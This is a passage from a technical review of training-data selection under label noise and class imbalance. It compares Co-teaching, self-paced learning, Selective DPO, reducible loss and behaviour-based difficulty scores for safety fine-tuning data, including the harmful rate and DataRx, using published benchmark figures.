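| 50 | 50% | 33.1% | 22.6% |
| 100 | 50% | 28.8% | 14.9% |

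With 20% wrong labels, Co-teaching helps when the imbalance is mild but does serious damage when it is severe. With 50% wrong labels, it does worse than ordinary training even at an imbalance ratio of 10. The CIFAR-10 test set has the same number of images in every class, so failures on rare classes strongly affect these averages. These failures would be much harder to see on a test set with the same imbalance as the training data.

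### The LNMBench study

LNMBench, a benchmark for medical images with wrong labels, provides some of the most detailed evidence on what happens to individual classes. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025; a different Ma) used it in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* to compare ten methods with ordinary training on seven datasets, running each experiment three times. Unless stated otherwise, the accuracy figures below are averages over the last five passes of training.

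Some of the datasets contain real annotation errors. Ma and colleagues added errors to the others, either at random or in a way meant to imitate human mistakes. For the latter, they trained a model on correct labels, gave each image its own probability of being mislabelled, and drew the wrong label from the alternatives that were plausible according to this model. All LNMBench results on added errors in the rest of this section use this more realistic kind. Ma and colleagues also used the true error rate to set the share of examples that Co-teaching keeps. Developers rarely know this rate in practice, so the comparison somewhat favoured Co-teaching.

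DermaMNIST contains about 10,000 images of skin lesions in seven classes, one much larger than the rest. With 20% of the labels wrong, Co-teaching kept almost all the correctly labelled images of the largest class. Early in training, it discarded every correctly labelled image of two minority classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. Its overall accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training.

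The two classes disappeared because their correctly labelled images had higher losses than most of the mislabelled images in the dataset. In the largest class, by contrast, correctly labelled images had much lower losses than mislabelled ones. Keeping 80% of the 7,008 training images means discarding about 1,400, so the rule can discard an entire small class without exceeding its quota.

With 50% of the labels wrong, the overall result reversed, and Co-teaching scored 65.7% against 55.4% for ordinary training. The improvement came from the largest class, so overall accuracy hid that Co-teaching still did worse on most types of lesion.

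Another experiment isolates the effect of imbalance more cleanly, using PathMNIST, a collection of tissue images in nine classes of roughly similar size. With 20% of the labels wrong, Co-teaching was more accurate than ordinary training on every class. Ma and colleagues then removed images to create a long-tailed version with an imbalance ratio of 100. Co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy, at 87.6% against 82.5%, but it was now less accurate than ordinary training on the minority classes. The overall figure hid this loss because gains on the common classes outweighed it.

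### When excluding high-loss examples helps

On several other datasets, Co-teaching did much better than ordinary training. On BloodMNIST, which contains images of eight types of blood cell, Co-teaching scored 86.2% and ordinary training 63.8% when half of the labels were wrong. Part of this gap arose because ordinary training went on to memorise the wrong labels, but Co-teaching also had a much higher peak score during training, 89.3% against 75.2%. On the original PathMNIST, again with half of the labels wrong, Co-teaching scored 86.5% and ordinary training 56.5%. On OrganCMNIST, a dataset of abdominal scans, the scores were 82.1% and 65.8%.

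BloodMNIST, which Ma and colleagues classify as imbalanced, is only mildly so. *Beyond Small-Loss* (Li and Wang, 2026) puts the ratio of the dataset's largest class to its smallest at about 5, compared with about 54 for ISIC2019, a larger collection of skin lesion images. This agrees with the CIFAR-10 results at 20% wrong labels, where Co-teaching helped at a ratio of 10 and failed at 50. There is no reason to expect a universal cut-off, though, because the outcome also depends on how many labels are wrong and in what way.

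Li and Wang tested the second of these on ISIC2019. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones. When 40% of the images had random wrong labels, Co-teaching scored 50.5% and ordinary training 45.4%. When the same share were instead mislabeled as similar-looking lesions, Co-teaching scored 35.1% and ordinary training 53.6%.

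In the second case, Co-teaching correctly identified none of the test images from the three smallest classes, while ordinary training identified 50% to 72% of the images in each. Co-teaching's overall accuracy was still 68.1%, because it did very well on the two largest classes. The failure occurred with all three pre-trained networks that Li and Wang tried, but not on BloodMNIST. This strongly supports the LNMBench result, but the two results are not fully independent, because ISIC2019 includes the images from which DermaMNIST was made.

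A random wrong label usually gets a high loss, because a model that has learned anything about the classes gives that label a low probability. A melanoma labelled as an ordinary mole is a more plausible error, especially if moles are by far the largest class, so its loss may be lower than that of a correctly labelled rare lesion. Errors in safety data are likely to be closer to the melanoma example, because annotators are more likely to disagree about borderline requests than to label them at random.

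Real annotation errors were even harder for Co-teaching. DRTiD, one of the LNMBench datasets, consists of retinal photographs that community health workers graded for diabetic eye disease on a five-point scale. A panel of experts provided the correct grades. Co-teaching scored 38.3% overall, compared with 46.4% for ordinary training. It matched ordinary training on the first three grades but failed completely on the last two. If the classes follow the usual order of severity, those two are the most advanced stages of the disease, which doctors would least want to miss.

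### Direct tests of self-paced learning

All of these experiments used image classifiers. Co-teaching settles on a fixed share of the data, but the last round of the 2010 algorithm uses the full dataset and might have recovered the missing classes if it lasted long enough.

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Xia and colleagues on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They cut the digits 0 to 4 to 1% of their original number, so that these five digits together made up about 1% of the training pool. They also made between 10% and 40% of the labels wrong. One of the methods they tested was the self-paced version of MentorNet, a technique for weighting training examples.

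The rare digits made up about 1% of the pool but only 0.10% to 0.15% of the examples that self-paced MentorNet selected, so selection reduced their share by a factor of about seven to ten. Co-teaching was similar, at 0.05% to 0.12%. The share would have returned to about 1% if MentorNet had eventually admitted the whole pool, so the experiment tests a self-paced rule that keeps excluding examples, which is riskier than one that eventually admits them all.

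The exclusion clearly affected what the networks learned. About half of the test images show one of the rare digits, and the accuracy of all the existing methods fell sharply early in training. Xia and colleagues' method, which gives rarely selected examples another chance, raised the rare digits' share to between 0.3% and 0.6%. That is still below their share of the pool, but with 10% wrong labels the method improved test accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points, which suggests that a few extra examples can matter a great deal when a model has hardly seen a group.

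*SelectNet* (Liu, Gao and Yang, 2019) reports an apparent counterexample. The experiment kept labels for only 1% of the images in four CIFAR-10 classes and put the other 99% into an unlabelled pool. Every ten passes, the self-paced baseline added pool images that the current model assigned to one of the four rare classes with a loss below 0.6. With one standard network, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 78.9%. Repeating the existing rare images until the classes were equal in size raised it to only 66.3%.

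But this baseline kept all the original labelled images and could add only images that the model classified as rare, so the threshold could not make the rare classes any rarer. The result shows that preferring low-loss examples can be useful when selecting extra data for a rare group. The experiment did not test what happens when the same threshold selects among both common and rare examples.

In *Balanced Self-Paced Learning for AUC Maximization*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examine that competition in two-class tasks. They argue that selecting on difficulty alone severely imbalances the selected examples between the two classes, and they add a term to the self-paced objective that penalises unequal proportions. Their argument supports the idea that the problem comes from self-paced learning itself, not just from Co-teaching.

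Language models may fare better or worse than these classifiers. A pre-trained model may have learned enough about a rare type of request that the right answer has a fairly low loss from the start. Pre-training did not solve the problem for the rare classes in Li and Wang's experiments, but they froze the pre-trained networks and trained only a small classifier on top, which left the model less room to adapt than fine-tuning usually does. Safety data also rarely comes with a reliable list of groups. In LNMBench, every image had a known class, so researchers could see that two classes had disappeared, whereas a new type of jailbreak may not have a name until someone notices that the model fails on it.

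## What a high loss can mean

A loss of 4 means only that the model gave the answer a probability of about 2%. This can happen for at least three reasons. The example may be valid but not yet learned, such as a correct refusal of a kind of disguised request the model has rarely seen. The label may be wrong. Or the example may be beyond the model's capacity, so that training on it achieves little or even makes the model worse.

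These cases call for different responses. A developer should train on a valid example that the model has not learned, probably more than once. They should correct a wrong label, or remove the example if nobody can correct it. An example beyond the model's capacity is worth setting aside, because a stronger model may be able to use it. A loss threshold can't distinguish these cases, and the skin lesion results show how easily a similar rule can treat a minority class as noise.

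An example can have a high loss for more than one reason, such as when a rare request also has a wrong label. An example that looks too hard after one pass over the data might also look easier after five.

### Learning and forgetting

How fast a model learns an example does not show why the example has a high loss. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) compared mislabelled, rare and "complex" examples, the last of which come from groups that take more data or a more powerful model to learn. Networks learned all three slowly. In one experiment, each class contained five subgroups of between 32 and 500 images, and the network tended to learn images from smaller subgroups later.

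One method distinguishes mislabelled, rare and complex examples by how quickly a network forgets them. It splits the data in half at random and trains a network on one half until it classifies every example correctly. It then trains the network only on the other half and records when the network begins to get each of the original examples wrong. The network forgot mislabelled examples quickly and rare ones slowly, and it mostly remembered complex ones. This makes sense because the second half contains many correctly labelled examples that resemble a mislabelled one, and training on them moves the prediction back towards the right label. The second half contains few examples that resemble a rare one, so training on it changes that prediction little.

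With 10% wrong labels in CIFAR-10, when the network forgot an image identified the mislabelled ones with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it learned an image scored 0.74. If the data contained wrong labels, removing the examples the network forgot first improved accuracy on new images. Removing large numbers of the examples it learned last, which are roughly the ones a frozen loss threshold leaves out, did more damage than removing the same number at random.

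The test has a weakness that matters for safety data. It worked because the wrong labels were random, so the second half mostly contradicted them. If annotators make the same error throughout a dataset, both halves will contain it, and further training will reinforce the wrong answer.

### The case for dropping hard examples

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* that some examples may do harm even when their labels are right. Their paper provides the best evidence for leaving hard preference pairs out of DPO altogether.

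Every pair has the same loss at the start of DPO, so Gao and colleagues needed models that had already had some DPO training to score difficulty. They split the data randomly in half, trained a model on each half, and used each model to compute the loss on the other half. They scored only unseen pairs because a model can memorise the pairs it trains on, which would make hard pairs look easy. They did this three times and averaged the three scores for each pair.

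They also checked that the score measures something stable. For 300 test pairs, they recorded the training step after which a model reliably favoured the preferred answer, across 40 runs with four models. The models learned the pairs in much the same order from run to run, and this order had a correlation of about 0.93 with the held-out loss for each model.

Selective DPO trains on the pairs with the lowest held-out loss, from easiest to hardest. The main comparison used the easiest half of UltraFeedback-binarized, a dataset of general instructions, each with a better and a worse answer. The trained models were tested on AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 prompts. The table also includes a length-adjusted version of this win rate and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

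| Model | Measure | DPO | Selective DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Win rate | 12.5% | 28.9% |
| Mistral-7B | Win rate, adjusted for length | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 30.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Win rate | 15.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | Win rate, adjusted for length | 18.2% | 24.9% |
| Llama-3-8B | Mathematics | 54.8% | 48.8% |

Gao and colleagues report a 9–16% gain in win rate, by which they mean percentage points. Adjusting for answer length removes roughly a quarter to a third of the gain, and they acknowledge that their method favours longer answers. They also took the win rates for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper, but they found a gain in their own controlled runs too, on four models and two datasets.

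Those runs suggest that most of the benefit came from excluding the hard pairs rather than from sorting. When the models trained on all the pairs from easy to hard, performance fell as they reached the hardest ones. When they trained only on the easy pairs, a random order did about as well as a sorted one. If this held for safety data, it would count against the 2010 version of self-paced learning, which always finishes on the full dataset.

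Gao and colleagues tested whether the hard pairs were simply mislabelled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the hardest 40% of pairs. The swap did not prevent the drop in performance, which is good evidence that most of those pairs were not labelled backwards. A substantial minority could still have been. If a quarter of the pairs were backwards, swapping all of them would correct that quarter and spoil the rest.

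The paper's examples suggest that high-loss pairs are a mixture of hard tasks and wrong labels. Around the point where performance began to fall, about 60% of the way up the ranking, the labels looked right but the tasks were hard, such as adding a 15-digit number to an 8-digit one or translating from Japanese into Filipino. Some pairs at the very top had the wrong answer marked as preferred. In one, the task is to punctuate a short title. The rejected answer does so, while the preferred one goes on to a long description of the coast of Alaska.

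The evidence for a capacity limit comes from three sizes of the same model, Qwen-2.5, trained on a smaller and cleaner dataset. The best share of the data to keep was 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion model, and 81% for the 14-billion model. These figures are approximate because each is the peak of a curve fitted to ten runs, but the best share clearly rises with model size. Pairs that were easy for a small model were usually easy for a larger one too.

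This supports setting hard examples aside for a stronger model instead of deleting them. However, every run made only one pass over the data, and larger models may need fewer passes. With more passes, the 3-billion-parameter model might have learned from some of the pairs it failed to use.

### Average helpfulness and rare failures

A higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is weak evidence of safety. If the model now handled 1% of the prompts badly, or about eight of the 805, losing all of them would lower the win rate by at most one percentage point. A gain of 10 to 16 points would easily hide that drop. Also, none of the benchmarks in the paper measures whether a model refuses harmful requests.

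The mathematics results show that the concern is realistic. Selective DPO scored below ordinary DPO on GSM8K with all four models, although the difference was small for two. Gao and colleagues attribute Mistral's large drop to two causes. Mathematical pairs were concentrated among the hard ones that the method excluded, and the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the automatic marking rejected. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back to 28.6%.

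Performance on disguised harmful requests could fall in the same way if they are also concentrated in the hard half. A developer would notice a fall in mathematics performance because standard tests cover it, but could much more easily miss a fall in refusals of one unusual type of request.

There is also evidence that training on hard pairs in general can help. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) kept only the 10% of pairs with the lowest values inside σ in the DPO loss, which are the pairs with the highest loss under the scoring model. For each of four datasets, a model trained on this tenth had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2 than one trained on all the data. With UltraFeedback, the win rates were 19.5% for the tenth and 16.8% for the full dataset.

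It also beat Selective DPO when both methods kept 10% of the data. The comparison is not quite fair to Selective DPO, because Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few pairs limits a model to the simplest ones, and they recommend keeping at least half. Qi and colleagues also computed their scores with a model that had already completed preference training, rather than with models like the one they were going to train. A pair that is hard for a well-trained model may be informative, while one that is hard for a weaker model may only confuse it.

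They also trained reward models, which predict which of two answers people would prefer. Training on the hardest tenth of the pairs raised accuracy on a set of safety comparisons by between 1.4 and 4.3 percentage points. This is encouraging, although recognising the better answer is different from giving it. Accuracy on reasoning fell for all four datasets, in one case from 83.5% to 61.4%. So keeping only the hardest pairs or only the easiest can damage a particular skill.

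The theory also assumes that the answer labeled as preferred is the better one. The method ranks pairs highest when the scoring model scores the other answer higher, so it would select pairs with reversed labels first. The reported results on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data are competitive, so this may matter less in practice than in theory.

Both of these methods choose the data once, before training, so neither is self-paced. *RAISE* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a self-paced variant on a 3-billion-parameter language model, using 52,000 general instructions. The model averaged 51.1% on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 52.7% before any fine-tuning and 54.2% after training on randomly chosen examples. Lv and colleagues argue that going from easy to hard by loss "may discard valuable hard samples". But every selection method in the comparison had a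 very small budget, equivalent to three passes over 1% of the data. The self-paced run may have ended while it was still working through easy examples, so the result is best seen as a warning about stopping early.

### Wrong labels in safety datasets

Wrong labels are, in a sense, common in safety data, but many of them probably have low losses. That would weaken the argument for excluding high-loss examples.

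The audit by Kumar, Smith and Yadav covered 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 from HH-RLHF. GPT-4o-mini classified every answer as safe or unsafe under a policy on dangerous content, hate speech, sexual material and harassment. Since it judged most of the preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF unsafe and most of the rejected answers in HH-RLHF safe, the labels might seem to be mostly backwards. The published totals are enough to work out all four combinations, and they show something different:

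| Preferred answer | Rejected answer | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Unsafe | Safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Truly backwards pairs, like the one about Senator Warren's address, are rare in both datasets. Both answers are unsafe in most PKU-SafeRLHF pairs and safe in most HH-RLHF pairs.

The annotators had mostly labelled the answers correctly. They were marking which answer was safer or more helpful, and the safer of two answers can still be harmful, so the labels are wrong only if a developer reads them as "safe" and "unsafe". In one PKU-SafeRLHF prompt, a user asks how to hide a licence plate to get free petrol, and the preferred answer suggests putting the plate in the boot.

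How to correct a preference pair depends on what is wrong with it. If the preferred and rejected answers are reversed, swapping them fixes the pair. If both answers are unsafe, swapping them doesn't help, and the pair needs a new preferred answer. If both are safe, the pair may be useful for teaching helpfulness, but it contains no example of what to avoid.

A loss threshold is a poor way to find either kind. If one of two unsafe answers is clearly milder, a model may quickly learn to rank them as the annotators did, so the pair's loss will be low. The pair would then enter training early and teach the model to favour an unsafe answer over a worse one. The forgetting test would probably miss it too, because the annotators followed the same convention throughout the dataset.

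GPT-4o-mini's errors affect these figures, but not enough to change the conclusion. Kumar, Smith and Yadav compared its verdicts with human ones on 200 responses and found 93% agreement. People disagreed with 13 of its 100 "safe" verdicts and only one of its 100 "unsafe" verdicts. If the same error rates applied to the two datasets, the share of safe rejected answers in HH-RLHF would fall from 87% to about 76%, and the share of unsafe preferred answers in PKU-SafeRLHF would rise from 82% to about 84%. This correction is rough because the comparison used responses to safety benchmarks, not answers from the datasets.

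Kumar, Smith and Yadav kept only the pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one for their experiments on easy-first safety training. This filtering depends on what the answers contain, so no score based only on the current model's loss could have made the same selection.

### Reducible loss

A second model can help separate valid hard examples from the rest. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022) set out to choose the training examples that would most improve predictions on data kept apart from the main training set. Trying out every candidate would take far too much computation, so they used Bayes' rule as a shortcut.

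Let D be the data that the model has trained on so far, H the answers in the held-out set, and y the answer in a candidate example. Then

log p(H | D, y) = log p(H | D) + log p(y | D, H) − log p(y | D)

The left side measures how well the model would predict the held-out answers if it also trained on the candidate. The first term on the right is the same for every candidate, so only the other two affect the ranking. Loss is −log p, so the best candidate is the one with the largest value of

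loss after training on D − loss after training on D and H

The formula means that a candidate helps predict the held-out data to the extent that the held-out data help predict the candidate.

Updating the second model after every step would still be expensive. Mindermann and colleagues therefore train it once, on the held-out data alone, and define

reducible loss = current loss − held-out model's loss

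The following losses are invented, for a model that tends to comply with requests:

| Example | Current loss | Held-out model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question with a helpful answer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Disguised harmful request with a correct refusal | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Harmless question with a refusal attached by mistake | 4.0 | 4.5 | −0.5 |

With λ = 1, self-paced learning would select only the first example, which the model has already learned. A rule that favours high losses would treat the other two as equally valuable. Reducible loss ranks the correct refusal far higher, because the held-out data make that refusal more predictable but not the mistaken one.

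An example too hard for both models would also have a low reducible loss, since both would predict it badly. A developer therefore can't use the method to decide whether to correct an example or save it for a stronger model.

Mindermann and colleagues repeatedly drew a large random batch and trained on the 10% of examples with the highest reducible loss. On CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels, this gave a final accuracy of 60%, while random selection gave 50%. Choosing the examples with the highest ordinary loss gave only 4%, because it selected so many wrong labels. On Clothing-1M, which has more than a million clothing photographs with labels from the web, selecting by reducible loss gave 72% accuracy and random selection gave 70%. On average across several types of network, selecting by reducible loss matched random selection in about one-eighteenth as many training steps.

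### Groups missing from the held-out set

Now suppose the held-out set contains no disguised harmful requests. A model trained on it will probably comply with such requests, and might give the correct refusal a loss of 4.4 instead of 1.0. The reducible loss of the correct refusal then drops from 3.0 to −0.4, almost the same as that of the mistaken refusal, which makes a valid rare case hard to distinguish from a wrong label.

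Mindermann and colleagues observed a milder version of this. They kept all the images from 20 classes of CIFAR-100 and only 6% of those from the other 80. Selecting by reducible loss yielded somewhat fewer images from the scarce classes than random selection would have. The held-out set also contained few images from those classes, so the held-out model had a higher loss on them. This suited their purposes, because the scarce classes were just as scarce in the test data. It could be a serious fault in safety training, where a rare request can matter a great deal.

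A small held-out model could cause a similar problem. Mindermann and colleagues found that a held-out model with 21 times fewer parameters than the main model worked well on ordinary image datasets, so the method needs much less compute. But a model that small might fail to learn a subtle type of attack even when the held-out set includes it, and the main model would then train on that attack less often.

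The paper acknowledges that its method could either favour or neglect minority groups, and suggests using an unbiased held-out set to specify that all groups matter equally. The held-out set lets a developer build in prior knowledge, which plain self-paced learning does not allow. Adding correctly answered examples of a rare attack to this set should raise the scores of similar examples in the training pool. But the developer has to know about the attack first and get the answers right.

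### Reducible loss since 2025

A newer version for language models, from *Holdout-Loss-Based Data Selection for LLM Finetuning via In-Context Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025; a different Zhang), replaces the second model with held-out examples in the prompt. It computes the loss on each candidate twice, once normally and once after showing the model the three most similar held-out examples. The candidate's score is the difference between the two losses. The method then weights each example in a batch from 0, for the lowest score, to 1, for the highest.

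The experiments used supervised fine-tuning and DPO on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged which of two models gave answers closer in meaning to the target answers, and it chose the new method over ordinary training in 61% to 85% of comparisons. Against the original reducible loss, the figure was between 47% and 57%, so the two methods performed about equally well. The new method added about 1.5% to training time, compared with 10% for the original. Weighting the examples worked better than dropping those with low scores.

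None of this tested safety, and the method still depends on the held-out set. When Zhang and colleagues used a held-out set of questions about sport, training examples about sport received higher scores, as intended. They warn that a noisy or unrepresentative held-out set could harm performance on new data even when the results look good. For a rare harmful request, the three most similar held-out examples might all be harmless requests with helpful answers. Showing these to the model would probably make the correct refusal less likely and so give that refusal a negative score.

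A related idea has appeared in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards instead of imitating answers. *Beyond Solvability* (2026) scores each task by multiplying the gap between the model's early reward and the maximum by the rise in reward during early training. A task with an average early reward of 0.2 out of 1 and a rise of 0.1 would score 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The score needs no held-out set, and it gives low priority both to tasks the model has nearly mastered and to those on which it is making no progress. But a task with no early progress scores zero even if the model would have begun to learn it later. This is a particular risk for rare tasks, because models tend to learn them late.

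## How difficulty is scored in safety data

Most of the selection methods so far are based on how well a model predicts an answer that someone has already written. In use, a model writes its own answer, and safety depends on that answer. How well a model predicts the written answer may not match how safe its own answer is, so several research groups now score difficulty by what the model does when it answers.

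### What the loss on a refusal measures

There are many safe ways to answer a harmful request, and the loss covers only one of them. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, took four harmful prompts and computed Llama-3-8B's loss on several kinds of answer, with no training in between:

| Answer | Loss |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary fixed text | 7.09 |
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 |
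| Fixed refusal with an explanation | 4.30 |
| Safe answer written for the prompt | 1.23 |

With λ = 2, self-paced learning would train on these requests if the dataset contained tailored answers and leave them out if it contained stock refusals. The sample is only four prompts, but the gap is large.

The loss on a stock refusal falls quickly. In another experiment, the model learned to reproduce a fixed refusal almost word for word within about 100 training steps, even on harmful prompts outside the training set. It learned an unrelated fixed sentence just as quickly. A low loss may therefore mean only that the model has memorised a phrase.

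Memorised refusals also become less effective after further fine-tuning. After safety fine-tuning on stock refusals, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 42% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. Further fine-tuning on 10,000 harmless instructions raised this to 80%. When the safety fine-tuning used tailored safe answers instead, the figures were 35% and 61%, which is still poor but clearly better.

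One partial remedy is to compute the loss on several refusals. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the likelihood of three sets of refusals before and after training: those the model itself is most likely to give, those other models are most likely to give, and 24 generic ones. If all three sets have become more likely, the model has learned to refuse, but if only its own refusals have, it has learned a particular string.

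Averaging over all the tokens in an answer can also hide shifts in individual tokens. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, found that when fine-tuning weakens refusals, the largest shifts are in the first few tokens of the response, where the model starts to comply instead of refusing, though some later tokens shift too.

Here are two invented prompts with invented numbers:

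| | Request for a story that explains how to break into a neighbour's email | Blunt request for a threatening letter |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | Stock refusal, 10 tokens | Reply in an unusual style, 40 tokens |
| Probability of the first token | 5% | 10% |
| Probability of each later token | 98% | 10% |
| Average loss | 0.32 | 2.30 |
| Harmful answers out of 64 | 60 | 0 |

The model rarely starts to refuse the story request, but given the first word of a stock refusal, it predicts the rest almost perfectly. The nine tiny losses after the first word lower the average loss. The model always refuses to write the threatening letter, but it words its refusals differently from the annotator's.

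A threshold of λ = 1 would class the story as easy and the letter as hard, which is the reverse of how the model behaves. The mistake would do no harm here, because the story request, which the model gets wrong, would enter training first. But if the story request came with the oddly worded reply, the threshold would hold back a prompt that the model fails 94% of the time. Adding up the token losses doesn't help either, since the totals, 3.2 and 92, differ mainly because one answer is longer and its wording less predictable.

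### Loss compared with behaviour

No published study appears to have compared loss with a behavioural score as rules for selecting from the same safety data. The available evidence is indirect but suggests that the two often disagree.

Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used the log-probability of the words "I can't" as a stand-in for refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They also had a language model judge the full answers, and it classed about 63% of the answers to harmful prompts as refusals. The log-probability was very low even for prompts that Llama refused. When they fitted a simple model to predict it, the cut-off that best separated refusals from other answers was about −28, or a loss of 28. This is probably because Llama tends to word its refusals differently. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues found that half of the answers that a related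 Llama model gave to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information".

Some results from Kumar, Smith and Yadav are consistent with this. Two of the training methods they tried on Qwen3-8B produced models that gave the safe answer a higher probability than the unsafe one in 86.1% and 86.0% of held-out pairs. Yet one model answered 45.9% of AdvBench requests harmfully and the other 17.1%. The pairs and the requests came from different datasets, so differences in the prompts may explain part of the mismatch between the two measures.

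Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues also tested whether perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average loss per token, predicted how much a safety-tuned model's safety declined during later fine-tuning. They used the original model to calculate the perplexity of each safety-tuned model's answers, a measure of how unusual those answers were for the original model. The correlation was between 0.49 and 0.67 within a single combination of model and dataset, but only 0.28 overall. They recommend perplexity for screening and warn against using it in place of a safety test.

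### The harmful rate

The most direct alternative is to have the model answer the same prompt many times and count the failures. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) start with a prompt and no written answer. They sample 64 responses from the model, and three judge models label each one. The harmful rate is the share of responses that at least two judges label harmful.

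They scored 5,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreaks, on two models:

| Responses judged harmful | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None of the 64 | 2,607 | 2,504 |
| Some | 2,388 | 2,488 |
| All 64 | 5 | 8 |

All the prompts were written as attacks, but about half never worked on either model. Of those that sometimes worked on the larger model, 31% had a harmful rate below 5%, and only 10% had a rate of 60% or more.

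A prompt that scores zero may still be unsafe. If a prompt draws a harmful response 1% of the time, there is a 53% chance that 64 samples will contain none. Like loss, the harmful rate does not measure severity, which Gupta and colleagues suggest adding to the score.

Gupta and colleagues also dropped the prompts to which the model never gave a safe response, because their method trains the model on one of its own safe responses. This removed only 13 prompts across the two models, but they were the hardest in the pool. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a stronger model could supply safe responses for these prompts.

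The rate also depends on the judge model. Of the four that Kumar, Smith and Yadav compared, GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often, at 93%, and the worst agreed 82% of the time.

Scores also depend on what the judges look for. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) recorded whether each of 91,090 answers was a refusal and whether a safety classifier labeled it harmful. The two labels disagreed in 9,653 cases, or about 11%. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a model of about one billion parameters often became more compliant and less harmful at the same time. This may be because small models write less coherent answers, which can be attempts to comply without containing anything dangerous.

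### Similarity to a safe and an unsafe answer

Kumar, Smith and Yadav use a much cheaper score, by which they ordered training pairs from easy to hard. It takes a prompt, a safe answer, an unsafe answer and one response sampled from the model. A sentence encoder, which is a small model that gives texts with similar meanings similar lists of numbers, converts the three answers into vectors. The score is

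margin = cos(model's response, safe answer) − cos(model's response, unsafe answer)

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If a response has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe answer and 0.5 to the unsafe one, the margin is 0.3 and the example counts as fairly easy. With similarities of 0.4 and 0.7, the margin is −0.3 and the example counts as hard.

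Scoring difficulty by judging a response the model generates gives credit for a refusal worded differently from the target response, which the loss may not. But the score depends on a single response, so a prompt that draws harmful responses half the time could land at either end of the difficulty ranking by chance.

The encoder also cuts off each text after 256 tokens, while the model's response can run to 512. A response that opens with warnings and becomes harmful later could therefore look safe. Kumar, Smith and Yadav expect this to matter little because the safety-relevant part usually comes early.

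A more basic weakness is that texts with similar meanings can differ in safety. For example, a careful explanation of why not to send a phishing email shares much of its subject matter with the email itself. A stronger encoder might separate the two better, but none was tested.

### DataRx

Fine-tuning a model for an ordinary task such as mathematics can weaken its refusals, and developers often mix in some safety data to prevent this. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, propose a way to choose that data using the model's hidden states, the numbers that each of its layers produces while processing text. Their method has three steps:

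1. Average the hidden states for 100 refusals of harmful requests, and separately for 100 harmful answers. This gives a "refusal centre" and a "compliance centre" in each layer.
2. Score any answer by its cosine similarity to the refusal centre minus its similarity to the compliance centre, averaged over all layers.
3. Apply this score to the safe answer in the dataset and to the model's own answer, and subtract the second result from the first.

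A large gap means that the dataset's answer is much more of a refusal than the model's current answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to deface Mount Rushmore. The dataset's refusal scores 0.14. The model's own answer, which calls the idea illegal but includes harmful suggestions, scores −0.10. The gap of 0.24 puts the example near the top of the ranking.

An example near the bottom asks how to slip an insect into someone's food. The model's refusal scores 0.16, while the dataset's supposedly safe answer goes along with the request and scores −0.11, a gap of −0.27. Both written answers would probably have a high loss, since neither resembles what the model would say. A loss threshold would then exclude both, but DataRx keeps the useful one and rejects the bad one.

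Zhang, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, coding and translation. For every 100 task examples, they added one safety example from either BeaverTails or Aegis, two public safety datasets. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks and three safety benchmarks. The balanced selection column shows results for a rule from *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) that samples refusals evenly across types of harm.

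| Model | Safety data | None added | Random | Balanced | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | BeaverTails | 20.2% | 59.2% | 27.9% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BeaverTails | 19.1% | 50.1% | 22.7% | 12.3% |
| Mistral-7B | BeaverTails | 78.8% | 88.3% | 71.7% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Aegis | 20.2% | 7.5% | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Aegis | 19.1% | 13.8% | 5.7% | 4.6% |
| Mistral-7B | Aegis | 78.8% | 37.8% | 32.9% | 30.0% |

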